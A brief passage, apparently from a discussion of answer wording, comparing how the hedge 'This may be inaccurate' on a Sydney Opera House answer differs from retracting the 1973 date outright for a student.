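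The original Opera House answer ends with "This may be inaccurate", which is likewise too weak to retract the date. It gives the student a reason to check 1973, whereas "Ignore the date I gave" would leave them with no date to check.
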